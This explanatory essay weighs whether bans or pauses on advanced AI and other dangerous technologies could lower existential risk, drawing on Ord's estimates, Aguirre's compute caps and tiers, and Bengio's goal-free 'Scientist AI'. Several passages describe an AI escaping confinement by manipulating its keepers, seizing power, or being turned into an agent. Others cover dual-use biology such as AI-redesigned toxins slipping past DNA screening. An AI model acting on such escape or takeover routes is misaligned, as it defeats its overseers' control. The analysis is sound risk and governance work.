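# Could a world restricted to safe technology avoid existential risk at an acceptable cost?

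## What does it mean to allow only safe technology?

Technological restraint is the deliberate choice not to develop or use a technology that people could build. More often, people build and use a dangerous invention, and make it safer as they learn from accidents. Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who wrote *The Precipice* (2020) about threats to humanity's survival, told the interviewer Andy Fitch that this method has a limit, because a society can learn from a disaster only if it survives. Nor can anyone run the thousand or so trials needed to measure a one per cent chance of ending civilisation accurately.

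Developers can respond by trying to get such a technology right the first time, which is what most work on AI safety attempts. This is chiefly an engineering problem for whoever is building the technology. Alternatively, the world can permit only a safe subset of technology, which is a political problem and requires everyone who could build the rest to hold back.

AI is the main case. Advanced AI means AI that matches or exceeds human experts across most tasks. It includes superintelligence, which is AI substantially better than humans at all cognitive tasks.

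### Forms and scopes of restraint

Restrictions on a technology can slow, pause or ban its development. Measures that slow development without stopping it include safety tests that are hard to pass, liability for harm, and limits on computing power. Some of these measures can change the pace even if only one country adopts them, and leaders of AI companies asked for something like this in 2026. A pause stops development completely but is meant to end, either on a set date or once stated conditions are met. A ban has no fixed end date, and a permanent ban is meant never to be lifted.

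A permanent ban has to cover much more than a pause. A pause can target the way people build AI today, with large clusters of specialised chips, and leave later methods for others to deal with. A permanent ban also has to stop every method that anyone will ever think of, so enforcing it takes an institution that can adapt as technology changes. Advocates do not always decide which of these they want. In *What if we just…didn't build AGI?*, for example, the blogger natezsharpe would like people to be able to discuss not building artificial general intelligence "right now, or maybe ever".

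Prohibitions vary in scope as much as in duration. One could cover only superintelligence, all advanced AI, or every technology that could end civilisation, including engineered pathogens and self-replicating machines. Banning only superintelligence would sacrifice the least, since people could still use AI that does expert work. But the permitted systems would then be close to the forbidden ones, because AI that does expert work can also do AI research. Banning all advanced AI would leave a wider safety margin but give up more. Only the broadest ban would address dangers unrelated to AI, and it would heavily restrict biology and medicine. A five-year pause on superintelligence is so different from a permanent ban on all dangerous technology that an argument against one may not apply to the other.

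### State risk and step risk

An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or any other event that permanently and drastically destroys humanity's long-term potential. Existential risk is the probability of such a catastrophe. Ord gave Fitch two examples in which people survive: a collapse that ruins the environment and keeps humanity foraging forever, and a "world in chains" under a global totalitarian regime. These examples complicate the case for restraint, because a policy that prevented extinction through permanent tyranny or, on some views, permanent stagnation would replace one existential catastrophe with another.

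State risk accumulates for as long as the world stays in a given condition. For example, every year that nuclear arsenals exist carries some chance of nuclear war. Step risk, which Ord calls transition risk, is the one-off risk of making a transition, such as building the first superintelligence. In a question to Ord, Fitch said the practical difference is that society should address state risks as fast as possible and manage transitions at a pace it can sustain. A world that practises restraint avoids the risk of the transition but remains exposed to state risk.

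How bad that is depends on the hazard rate, written h: the chance per year that a catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. Suppose h stays constant. Cut a period of T years into n equal slices. Humanity gets through each slice with probability of about 1 − hT/n, and through all of them with probability (1 − hT/n)ⁿ. As the slices shrink, that product approaches

e^(−hT),

which is the chance of lasting T years.

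| Hazard rate per year | Chance of lasting 100 years | Chance of lasting 1,000 years | Chance of lasting 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 0.005% | practically zero |
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

A risk of 0.1% a year looks tolerable over one lifetime, but it makes existential catastrophe very likely over a few thousand years. Ord told Fitch that a typical species in humanity's place would have about a million years left. For humanity to have a 50% chance of lasting that long, the annual risk h would have to fall to about one in 1.4 million.

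Step risk, by contrast, multiplies the chance of survival only once, by 1 − s, where s is the probability that the step ends in catastrophe. If we generously assume that a successful transition to superintelligence would remove every other existential risk, then at a state risk of 0.1% a year, abstaining for a century reduces the chance of survival as much as taking a step with a risk of about 10%. Abstaining for a millennium is equivalent to a step with a risk of 63%, and abstaining for ten years to one with a risk of only about 1%. A pause incurs both kinds of risk, since the step still comes at the end, but a ten-year pause would improve the overall chance of survival even if it lowered the step risk by only a little more than one percentage point. A permanent ban avoids the step risk, but this benefit has to be weighed against a state risk that accumulates indefinitely.

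Real hazard rates change over time. When h varies, the sum of each year's rate replaces hT, and a world that used its years of restraint to make itself safer could do much better than the table shows. Ord believes that the present is the most dangerous period humanity will ever face. He describes it as a narrow ledge that people have to walk along, and he does not think they can simply step back.

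### Forty years of argument about stopping

Most of the arguments against restraint had been published by 1986. In *Engines of Creation*, Drexler foresaw advanced AI and "assemblers", molecular-sized machines that could build things atom by atom and copy themselves. He asked whether anyone could stop the research and considered four ways of trying. One was for individual scientists to refuse to do it, but others would carry on. Another was for a country or an alliance to outlaw it, but the lead would then pass to a more repressive state, and no resistance would work against that state's new weapons.

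Drexler at first found a verifiable worldwide ban more promising, but comparing it with nuclear arms control made him doubt it would work. Bombs need rare isotopes and large plants, so negotiators can define what they are forbidding and inspectors can look for it. Biochemistry leads to nanotechnology in small steps, as ordinary computing does to AI, and each step brings medical, military or commercial rewards, so there is no natural place to stop. Because replicators would be microscopic and software is intangible, Drexler also doubted that anyone could rule out a breakthrough in a hidden laboratory or basement. The remaining option was to impose a ban by force. One power would have to conquer nuclear-armed rivals, and everyone else would have to trust it to hold back its own research and monitor the whole world indefinitely.

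Drexler still wanted delay, so long as it was selective and bought time for defences. The leading developer would release limited assemblers, which make only what their builders programmed them to make, and sealed laboratories that destroy their contents if anyone opens them. Meanwhile, it would prepare "active shields", automated defences modelled on the immune system. This is a kind of safe subset, but only for the public, because the leading developer would have the dangerous technology from the start, and Drexler could only hope that it would be trustworthy.

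His two objections to a worldwide ban concern definition and inspection. The definition objection is as strong as ever, but the inspection objection is weaker for AI than it was, at least for now, because the leading systems are trained only in enormous data centres.

Vinge (1993), a mathematician and novelist, was blunter in *The Coming Technological Singularity*. He argued that every advance in automation confers such an advantage ("economic, military, even artistic") that a law against it only ensures that somebody else gets there first. He expected progress to continue even if every government understood the threat and was in deadly fear of it. He also rejected Drexler's alternative. A confined mind that thinks a million times faster than its keepers would sooner or later give them advice that happened to free it. Rules strict enough to make a machine safe would also make it less able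 than machines without them, so competition would favour the dangerous models. Anyone who keeps to a safe subset of technology is at a similar disadvantage against those who do not. But Vinge's argument works against a ban that binds only some competitors, and he gives little reason why governments that were all terrified could not bind everyone.

Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, reread Drexler in 1999 and reached the opposite conclusion. In *Wired* (2000) he called for "relinquishment", meaning that people should stop developing the technologies that are too dangerous and limit their pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. He meant genetics, nanotechnology and robotics (which for him included intelligent machines), because their products might copy themselves and because a small group with the right knowledge could do the damage. Drexler's shields did not reassure him, because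 a planetary immune system could attack the biosphere it was meant to protect, just as immune systems sometimes attack the body.

Joy cited biological weapons as a precedent, since the United States gave them up unilaterally before the international convention of 1972. He acknowledged that the comparison is imperfect, because a ban is harder to verify the more the forbidden work resembles permitted work, and his three fields, unlike bomb-making, do not divide cleanly into military and commercial parts. He thought enforcement would require inspection on an unprecedented scale and a real loss of privacy. A list of forbidden technologies could also rest on mistaken forecasts. Joy judged that the breakthrough to assemblers was quite likely within 20 years, but nobody has made it.

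The inventor Ray Kurzweil had helped to alert Joy to these dangers and did not dispute them. According to Kurzweil (2000), in *Promise and Peril*, they disagreed about how narrowly to define the technology to be given up. He dismissed giving up all technology as neither desirable nor feasible. He thought giving up a whole field was untenable, because nanotechnology is where a general trend towards smaller parts leads, and hundreds of unrelated projects are pursuing it. He argued that a broad prohibition would also drive the work underground and leave deadly expertise only to the least responsible people. And it would mean telling cancer patients that researchers had cancelled their treatments because somebody might misuse the methods.

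Kurzweil did accept "fine-grained" relinquishment. One example was a guideline proposed by the Foresight Institute, which Drexler founded, that nanotechnologists build nothing that can replicate in a natural environment. Another was a design in which a replicator must fetch its instructions from a secure central server. He cited computer viruses as evidence that defences can keep up with threats, putting their damage at well under 0.1 per cent of the benefits of computing. This evidence is weak because defenders got better at stopping viruses by suffering many of them, and, as Ord points out, an existential threat allows no such practice.

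The most prominent recent case for a ban is narrower than Joy's. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025. In its online supplement, *Can a technology really be stopped?*, they single out AI and want most other technologies to advance faster. They think governments regulate medicines, housing and nuclear power far too much. Their ban would cover research and development towards more capable AI. Existing chatbots and self-driving cars could stay, and medical AI could continue under oversight if it did not become dangerously general. Inspectors could allow more uses if they were better able to tell what a chip is doing, so the limits on AI would depend partly on what is dangerous and partly on what can be verified.

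Yudkowsky and Soares also answer Vinge's competitive argument by pointing out that a superintelligence that kills everyone gives nobody an advantage, including its builder, so a state that understood this would have no reason to race. Their answer works only for governments that share their near-certainty of catastrophe. A government that put the chance at 5% might still rather take the risk itself than let a rival gain the advantage.

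A much larger coalition has asked for something less definite. The nonprofit Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that the work "will be done safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports it. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (22 October 2025) reported that the signatories ranged from Hinton, a pioneer of AI, to the political strategist Steve Bannon. By late July 2026 the institute had counted 71,390 signatures. Other AI stays in the safe subset, and in the Future of Life Institute's announcement, *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, the organisers look forward to AI tools that help people flourish.

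The Statement describes a pause, since it sets conditions for lifting its prohibition. But it sets no date and does not specify who would judge whether scientists agree or the public consents. Researchers at MIRI have drafted a treaty that would put such a prohibition into practice. If the consensus never came, the pause would become a permanent ban that nobody had chosen. Some signatories may be content with that outcome and others appalled by it, but all of them could sign the same wording.

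### Three tests

Anyone who proposes any form of restraint has to show three things. One is that it removes enough risk. A ban on superintelligence prevents the danger of building it, but does nothing directly about nuclear war or engineered pandemics, and may forgo an AI that would have helped against them. If the hazard rate from everything else is high, humanity remains at high risk even with the ban.

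The cost also has to be acceptable, both to people alive now, some of whom would die of diseases that advanced AI might have cured, and to later generations. That cost depends heavily on how long the restriction lasts. A ten-year delay would postpone the benefits for most people and deny them to those who die in the meantime, whereas a permanent ban would deny them to everyone.

Restraint also has to last as long as its purpose requires. If a ban collapses after thirty years, the world has lived through thirty years of state risk and then takes the step anyway, perhaps in a hurry or with a less careful builder in the lead. A pause has to hold only until its conditions are met, but a permanent ban has to hold for as long as anyone is able to build what it forbids, against every government and laboratory that would gain by breaking it.

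## Can safe technology be separated from dangerous technology?

To permit only safe AI, regulators need to draw a line that developers can follow and inspectors can check. They could limit training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model, or cap the capabilities a model shows in tests. Alternatively, they could permit only narrow systems, built for one purpose such as reading medical scans, or permit general systems only if their design gives them no goals of their own.

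Compute is the easiest criterion to check, because large training runs need thousands of specialised chips, and MIRI researchers have drafted a treaty that relies on it. But compute is only a proxy for capability, which is a proxy for danger. Capability tests measure danger more directly, though developers must build a model before anyone can test it, and testers can miss skills that users later find. In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Aguirre (2025) argues that building a model before judging it is itself dangerous, because people will want to use or steal something that cost so much to make.

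Limiting AI by purpose is harder than it sounds. In *Can a technology really be stopped?*, Yudkowsky and Soares exempt medical AI as long as the system isn't too general, but they don't say how to measure generality. A model that only reads scans is narrow, but one that also reads patient notes and the medical literature, and then plans treatment, is close to a general assistant.

### Aguirre's gates

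Aguirre, who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, wants to close two "gates". One leads to full artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as AI that can do roughly all human intellectual work on its own, at expert level or above. The other leads to superintelligence. In a 2023 version of the essay, he proposed only one gate, which relied entirely on computing limits. He wanted to cap the FLOP that go into a neural network and the speed at which it runs. His example of the first cap was 10²⁵ FLOP, which a top consumer graphics card would have taken about a thousand years to perform. By 2025 he had settled on a training cap of 10²⁷ FLOP, a hundred times higher, and a running cap of 10²⁰ FLOP per second. No existing model had used that much training compute, so the training cap would not have affected any of them.

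A cap at that level might prevent superintelligence, but Aguirre accepts that it probably would not prevent an AGI capable of disrupting civilisation. He therefore adds a test of three properties. A system has strong autonomy if it can carry out many-step tasks in the real world with little oversight, or if somebody could easily make it do so. It has strong generality if it handles many kinds of task, including some it wasn't trained for. It has strong intelligence if it matches human experts at what it does best or, for a general system, across a broad range of tasks. He thinks the worst dangers come from systems that have all three properties.

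| Tier | Systems | What the developer must do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Weak in all three properties | Nothing |
| 1 | Strong in one, such as AlphaFold (intelligence) or GPT-4 (generality) | Possibly show that the system is safe before releasing it |
| 2 | Strong in two, such as the game-playing program MuZero | Register the training; pass independent audits before release |
| 3 | Strong in all three | Get government approval before training; guarantee a bounded risk of major harm and a kill switch that nobody can remove |
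| 4 | Anything above either computing cap | Stop, unless an international agreement lifts the cap |

The AGI gate would allow a developer who met the tier 3 conditions to get a licence, though nobody yet knows how to meet them. Until an agency exists to issue licences, Aguirre would rely on the courts. Anyone who built a system with all three properties would be liable for any harm it did, even without negligence. A developer who could show that a system was weak, narrow or passive would face only the ordinary rules.

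Aguirre would count all the computation that contributed to a model's output, including the training of any model used to teach it. Otherwise, a company could train an enormous model, use its answers to teach a small one, and declare only the small one's training.

He calls the systems inside the gates Tool AI and claims that they can provide "(almost) everything humanity wants". AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, used about a hundred-thousandth of GPT-4's training compute. He says biologists need better instruments more than they need replacements. Existing general models also have uses that no one has exhausted, and he quotes the economist Michael Webb's guess that models of GPT-4's generation could power 20 or 30 years of growth. He concedes that curing all diseases would take longer without AGI and that this delay is a real loss. If something valuable does turn out to need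 AGI, he thinks people can wait until they know how to build AGI safely.

This is plausible, but AlphaFold is about the most favourable example he could have chosen. Its makers had a well-defined problem, a large public database of solved cases and a clear way of scoring answers, which much of medicine lacks. Webb's estimate is a guess about growth, so we can't use it to work out which diseases would go uncured. The advice to wait also makes sense only if the ban is eventually lifted. If the ban is permanent, "almost everything" has to be judged against whatever a safe AGI could have done over the whole future.

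### Useful systems without goals

Drexler returned to the problem of safe AI in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), where he proposed thinking of advanced AI as a collection of services, each of which performs a bounded task with limited time and resources. One service might translate a document, another might propose designs for a bridge, and a third might look for faults in those designs, with people choosing among the results. Some services would develop new ones, so AI could improve rapidly without any single system rewriting itself. Together, the services could do anything a general agent could, though none would need a long-term plan for the world.

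Gwern Branwen made the best-known objection in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016). Branwen argues that customers will keep turning tools into agents, because an agent is more profitable when it can act without waiting for a person to read its advice, and more capable when it can choose its own experiments and sources of information. Drexler expected people to build agents, but in a world already full of services of similar ability, which could help to contain them. This is more useful to a society managing the arrival of AI than to one that wants to forbid agents, because the permitted services would supply most of the parts needed to build them.

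Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, try to design an AI without agency. They hold that a dangerous agent needs intelligence, goals and "affordances" (ways of acting on the world), and that removing any one of these should prevent most ways of losing control. Their proposed "Scientist AI" would keep the intelligence, have no goals, and be able to act only by giving probabilities in answer to questions.

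It has two parts. A world model proposes theories that would explain the available data. An inference machine then uses those theories to estimate the probability that an answer Y to a question X is true. If D stands for the data and T for a theory, it aims at

P(Y | X, D) = Σ P(Y | X, T) × P(T | D),

where the sum runs over all the theories. A theory's weight, P(T | D), is proportional to how well it predicts the data multiplied by 2^(−L), where L is the length of the theory in bits. Suppose that two theories fit equally well and are equally short, and that a new drug has a 90% chance of causing liver failure according to one and 2% according to the other. The system reports 46%, whereas an ordinary neural network might settle on either theory and be confidently wrong.

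Bengio and colleagues give several reasons why such a system should not develop hidden aims. A theory that included a secret agenda would be longer, and ten extra bits would cut its weight by a factor of 1,024. The system starts afresh with each question, so it has no memory to help it pursue a plan. Every well-posed question has a single correct probability, so the system cannot choose an answer for its effects. A forecast can still change what it forecasts, as when a predicted bank failure starts a run on the bank. Users would therefore ask what would happen if nobody saw the answer.

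The reasons are good, but they apply to an ideal that a real network could only approximate. When the paper came out, the proposed training methods had worked only for small theories in particular fields.

A user can also create an agent from a Scientist AI that has no hidden aims, by repeatedly asking what a skilled agent would do next to achieve some goal, carrying out the answer and reporting the result. This loop has the goal and the memory that the Scientist AI lacks. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that a user might ask for help with a bioweapon. They propose using a second copy of the system to estimate the chance that an answer will lead to harm, and withholding the answer if that chance is too high. This copy must be at least as capable as the system it checks. They add that technical measures will not be enough without laws and treaties.

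A guard protects a system only while its operator leaves it switched on, and anybody who stole the model could run it without one. So a ban that draws its line by design still depends on who holds the model and who watches them, just as a ban based on compute does. Aguirre instead counts as autonomous any system that somebody could easily make autonomous. He admits that it may be hard to build a highly general and capable system that nobody could make autonomous, and suggests training models to be poor at planning or to avoid questions about what to do. If those methods fail, his definition still closes the loophole, but hardly any general, expert-level system would count as passive.

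A Scientist AI would be more useful during a temporary pause than under a permanent ban, because one of its three intended uses is to help researchers work out how to build superintelligence safely. That research is the purpose of a pause, and a permanent ban would prohibit it.

### Three hard cases

AI that designs proteins can help researchers make a vaccine by finding a molecule that holds a piece of a virus in the right shape. It could also help someone alter a toxin so that it still works but no longer looks like one. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann et al., 2025) tested this on computers, using freely available models to redesign 72 harmful proteins. The software that DNA suppliers use to spot dangerous orders missed many of the new versions. After the software was patched, it caught about 97% of the versions most likely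 to work.

None of the dividing lines described so far handles such a model well, because it needs little compute, has a narrow purpose and pursues no goals. Aguirre's test puts it in tier 1 with AlphaFold, although he notes that an expert virology system should probably go in a higher tier even if it is narrow and passive. This is sensible, but it means judging fields of knowledge one by one, which a general rule was supposed to make unnecessary. Controls on DNA suppliers may work better, since a design harms nobody until someone makes it.

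Coding models make the separation even harder, because writing, debugging and speeding up programs is both ordinary commercial work and a large part of AI research. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company adopted in May. In September it added that Claude was leading 26% of its AI research and development, under human supervision. That figure deserves some caution because the company used its own models to produce it. Even so, a permitted tool is already speeding up the work that a ban would forbid. A regulator could prohibit using the tool for AI research, but would then have to know what programmers worldwide were asking it to do.

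Mirror-image bacteria show that separation can be much easier. Many of life's molecules come in left-handed and right-handed forms. Living things build their proteins from left-handed amino acids and their DNA from right-handed sugars, and a mirror bacterium would reverse both. In December 2024 Adamala and 37 other scientists, some of whom had hoped to create such a cell, warned in *Confronting risks of mirror life* that it might evade the immune systems of people, animals and plants, because immune defences recognise molecules largely by shape. Viruses that infect bacteria would not recognise it either. The scientists thought that nobody could build one for at least a decade. They wanted no one to try unless compelling evidence showed that their fear was mistaken, and they asked funders not to pay for work towards it.

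The scientists who proposed banning mirror cells would still allow individual mirror molecules, which cannot reproduce and could make long-lasting drugs. Biologists have since disagreed about the steps between molecules and cells, such as building a mirror ribosome, which a mirror cell would need to make its proteins. Even so, a ban on mirror cells has advantages that a ban on AI lacks: a mirror cell is easy to define, none exists yet, no industry depends on them, and most of their promised uses don't require a living cell.

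### Mapping the dangers in advance

The warning about mirror life came before anyone had invented it. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković argues that people should try to do the same for technology in general. He is responding to Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, which holds that continued invention will eventually make the devastation of civilisation very likely unless governance becomes much stronger. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, where a black ball is a technology that destroys the civilisation that finds it. Ćirković would prefer to identify such technologies in advance and not develop them.

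He proposes a map like the "tech tree" of a strategy game, showing which inventions each invention depends on and where the dangerous branches lie. He argues that technology can always be mapped, because engineers develop every device through steps they can explain, mostly from techniques they already have. The map does not need every detail. A good mechanic knows which groups of parts in a car do what and which tend to fail, without being able to recite the full parts list. He points to existing methods, including one from the aerospace industry that scores competing technologies on several criteria, allows for vague judgements and combines the scores into a ranking.

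A ranking method needs a list of candidates, and the worst dangers may not be on it. Ćirković acknowledges that a technology nobody has predicted probably has weak links to present knowledge. Some dangers might also arise through effects on society, for instance if neurotechnology distorted public debate. He replies that experts have often called things impossible that soon became routine. Orville Wright, for example, said that no aeroplane would fly from New York to Paris. Ćirković therefore puts the burden of proof on the sceptics, but admits that this does not show the problem can be solved.

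The examples weaken his case more than they support it. Wright was as well placed as anyone to predict the future of aviation, and he got it wrong. The mechanic learned which parts fail from cars that had failed, and nobody can learn that way from technologies that end civilisation.

Sometimes even people who already use a technology don't see how it could be dangerous. In *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (2022), Urbina and colleagues described software that their company used to search for new medicines. It penalized toxic molecules. Before a conference on weapons, they reversed the penalty to see what would happen, and in less than six hours the software had listed 40,000 molecules, including the nerve agent VX. They made none of them, and turning a listed molecule into a weapon would take many more steps, but they had worked in the field for years without thinking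 of this misuse.

The case of mirror life suggests that mapping dangerous technologies works when the danger follows from well-understood science and someone thinks to look for it. This is a good reason to fund such searches, but it does not show that the technologies left unmarked are safe, as a permanent safe subset would require. A detailed map would also help anyone who wanted to find a black ball.

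### Changing the order of inventions

In *Existential Risks* (2002), Bostrom suggested a less demanding approach called differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up the ones that protect against them. Sandbrink and colleagues worked out the idea in *Differential Technology Development* (2022), distinguishing three kinds of technology worth bringing forward. Safety technologies make a risky invention less likely to go wrong, defensive ones limit the harm it can do, and substitutes provide the same benefit at less risk, as low-emission energy does. A Scientist AI could serve as all three if it arrived before capable agents.

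Delaying a dangerous technology until a defence is ready reduces risk by shortening the time people are exposed. Suppose a new biological technique adds 0.5% a year to the risk of catastrophe until a defence is ready. If the technique arrives ten years before the defence, the added risk comes to about 5%. If governments can delay the technique by eight years without delaying the defence, it falls to about 1%. People still get the technique eventually, so if the delay turns out to be a mistake, they lose some years of its use rather than the whole invention.

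With many inventions, a funder still has to guess whether they are protective. Researchers developed training on human feedback partly to make AI do what people want, but it also turned language models into products used by hundreds of millions of people, which drew more money into the race to develop AI. Sandbrink and colleagues claim only that people can sometimes foresee which technologies matter and sometimes change their timing. That may be enough for a pause, which gives defences a chance to catch up. A permanent ban needs a stronger claim, because no defence would ever make it acceptable to lift the ban.

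### Where the models of 2026 stand

Aguirre's first illustrative cap, proposed in 2023, was 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute. By mid-2025, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the AI industry, had found more than 30 models above it. It is harder to tell whether any model has passed the 10²⁷ FLOP cap proposed in 2025, because the leading companies do not publish their training compute.

The answer is clearer for Aguirre's three properties. He wrote in March 2025 that autonomy lagged behind the other two, but it has advanced quickly since. METR, which tests how long a task AI agents can manage, reported in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) that Claude Mythos Preview could complete, about half the time, tasks that take a skilled person at least 16 hours. METR does not trust its measurements beyond that length. Expertise has advanced as fast. Aguirre was impressed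 that OpenAI's o3 had solved 25% of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* reported that in September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of a corrected version.

Mathematics and software are unusually easy to test, so a developer could still argue that its model falls short of experts across a broad range of work. That argument would be harder to defend for a product sold as a general assistant that completes long tasks alone. On the ordinary meaning of Aguirre's definitions, the best models of 2026 belong in tier 3, so they would have needed government approval before training began. Any rule that permits only narrow systems or systems without goals would also exclude them.

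Adopting those lines now would therefore mean withdrawing products that people already use, and Aguirre himself observes that a system is exceedingly difficult to roll back once it has spread. The alternative, roughly what Yudkowsky and Soares propose, is to freeze AI at whatever exists when the ban begins. That limit is easy to define and takes little away from users, but its margin of safety shrinks with every new model developed before then. A freeze in October 2026 would leave laboratories with systems that already write most of the code at one leading AI company, so inspectors would have to police both how people used the permitted models and whether anyone was training a better one.

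## How much existential risk would remain without advanced AI?

A ban on advanced AI, however regulators defined it, would leave nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens and every other danger in place. The best-known estimates of these risks are in Ord's *The Precipice*, which gives the chance that each danger would cause an existential catastrophe within the next hundred years.

| Danger | Ord's estimate for the next 100 years |
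|---|---|
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Unforeseen dangers of human making | 1 in 30 |
| Other dangers of human making | 1 in 50 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 |
| "Naturally" arising pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |
| Asteroids, supervolcanoes and all other natural dangers | 1 in 10,000 |

The "other" dangers include dystopian regimes, nanotechnology and radical scientific experiments. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 17.8%, close to the total of 1 in 6 that Ord gives. Without AI, it is 8.7%, so a ban that worked perfectly would roughly halve the century's risk. Ord assumes in his total that humanity will make a serious effort to protect itself. If it doesn't, he thinks the risk is about twice as high.

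According to Risk Frontiers, a firm that models disasters, Ord reached his 1 in 10 for AI by starting from a typical expert's 50% chance that AI smarter than humans arrives this century. People working on the safety of such AI gave humanity an 80% chance of getting through the transition with control of its future. That leaves a 20% chance of failure if such AI arrives, or 10% after allowing for the 50% chance that it doesn't. The 20% is the right figure for deciding whether to build advanced AI, because the 10% includes the possibility that nobody manages to build it.

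It is also unclear which disasters the AI row covers. MichaelA's *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* lists several candidates, including an AI that seizes power, one that makes a catastrophic mistake while trying to obey, and one that faithfully serves a tyrant. Ord focuses on the first, but a ban would also prevent any of the others that require advanced AI.

Ord reviewed the four best-known risks in *The Precipice Revisited* (2024), without giving new numbers. He thinks the risk from climate change has fallen, partly because emissions are well below the worst projections. Scientists have also narrowed the likely warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide from 1.5–4.5°C to 2.5–4°C, which makes extreme outcomes less likely. Nuclear risk has risen since Russia invaded Ukraine, and Ord expected arsenals to grow after the last big arms treaty between Russia and the United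 States expired in early 2026. Researchers developed Covid vaccines in under a year, but AI is making it easier for people with little training to engineer a pandemic pathogen. Ord was encouraged that language models learn a great deal about human values from human writing, but discouraged that the world's largest companies had begun to race each other to develop AI.

### How good are these numbers?

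Ord warns that each estimate could easily be three times too high or too low. MichaelA finds even that range surprisingly narrow, and thinks some of the estimates may be off by orders of magnitude. There is no good way to settle this, because forecasters normally test their estimates by checking whether events they call 10% likely happen about 10% of the time, and nobody can do that with events that end civilisation.

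Other forecasters give much lower figures. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which specialists and superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting nearer events, debated these risks for months. The median specialist put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6%, and the chance of extinction by AI at 3%. The median superforecaster gave 1% and 0.38%. These figures leave out the permanent collapses and tyrannies that Ord counts, which explains some of the difference but probably not all of it. The institute later checked the short-range questions and found that both groups had underestimated how fast AI would progress. That is a reason to doubt their forecasts about AI, but it doesn't show which group is more accurate about extinction.

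There is much better evidence about natural dangers. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, start from the fact that *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. If the chance of natural extinction were μ a year, the chance of lasting that long would be

e^(−200,000μ).

If the extinction rate were 1 in 14,000 a year, the chance of humanity surviving as long as it has would be less than one in a million, so the true rate is almost certainly lower. At 1 in 87,000 a year, the chance would be about 10%, so the true rate is probably lower than that too. The same calculation for the roughly two million years of the genus *Homo* gives a bound of 1 in 870,000 a year, or about 1 in 8,700 a century, which is close to Ord's figure. These estimates could be biased because people can only look back on a past their ancestors survived,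 but Snyder-Beattie and colleagues judged that this was unlikely to affect their bounds.

This method works less well for the collapse of civilisation, because civilisation did not exist for most of those 200,000 years, and for natural pandemics, because air travel now spreads them around the world in days. It is almost useless for dangers that people have created. Humanity has survived 81 years with nuclear weapons, but the same calculation shows only that the annual risk is probably below 2.8%. A risk just under that limit would make catastrophe within a century almost certain. Ord's estimate for nuclear war is a thousandth of that, and the historical record is compatible with both.

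### Waiting compared with building

Even rough figures are enough to compare different kinds of ban. Suppose again that developing advanced AI carries a one-off existential risk of 10%, and that success would end every other risk. The table shows how long a world without advanced AI would take to accumulate the same 10% risk under three policies. It also shows how long that world would take to reach 20%, in case the one-off risk is that high.

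| What the policy prevents | Risk left per century | Time to accumulate 10% | Time to accumulate 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced AI only | 8.7% | 116 years | 245 years |
| Also engineered pandemics and Ord's "unforeseen" and "other" dangers | 0.32% | 3,300 years | 7,000 years |
| Everything except natural dangers | 0.01% | 105,000 years | 223,000 years |

Banning AI alone and banning every dangerous technology are therefore very different policies. With a ban on AI alone, waiting becomes the riskier choice after a century or two. With the broadest ban, waiting could remain the safer choice for longer than farming has existed, but governments would have to do far more than forgo new inventions. They would have to dismantle their nuclear arsenals, stop environmental damage, roll back much of modern biology and prevent dangers that nobody has yet foreseen. An advocate who cites the low natural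 risk to argue that waiting is safe enough is assuming the broadest ban, even if the proposal covers only AI.

The 116-year figure could easily be wrong. If the non-AI risk is three times lower than Ord's estimates imply, the figure rises to about 360 years, and if it is three times higher, it falls to 35. But someone who thinks Ord exaggerates every risk equally should reach nearly the same answer as Ord, because the figure depends on the ratio of the AI risk to the rest. Subtracting the superforecasters' 0.38% for AI from their 1% total leaves about 0.6% for other causes of extinction by 2100. At that rate, the other risks would add up to 0.38% in about 48 years. Medians don't subtract exactly, so this is only a rough check. Although the superforecasters were far less worried than Ord, their estimates give less reason to wait than his do.

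The risks in Ord's table also affect one another. AI that can teach someone to make a pathogen raises the risk of engineered pandemics, so banning it should lower that risk as well. AI that could detect new diseases or design vaccines would reduce the risk. A ban on advanced AI would remove both effects, and Ord's figures don't show which is larger.

### When to stop waiting

The comparison so far treats the risk of building advanced AI as fixed. If researchers are making it safer every year, a delay has a benefit to set against the risk from everything else. In 2021 Damon Binder proposed a simple rule for deciding when to stop. Let S(t) be the chance that humanity reaches year t without a catastrophe, and p(t) the chance that a superintelligence built in that year turns out well. The overall chance of success is S(t) × p(t). A short delay raises p but lowers S at the background hazard rate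 h, so waiting pays as long as

p′(t)/p(t) > h,

where p′(t) is the improvement in p per year. The best time to build is when the proportional gain in safety has fallen to the hazard rate.

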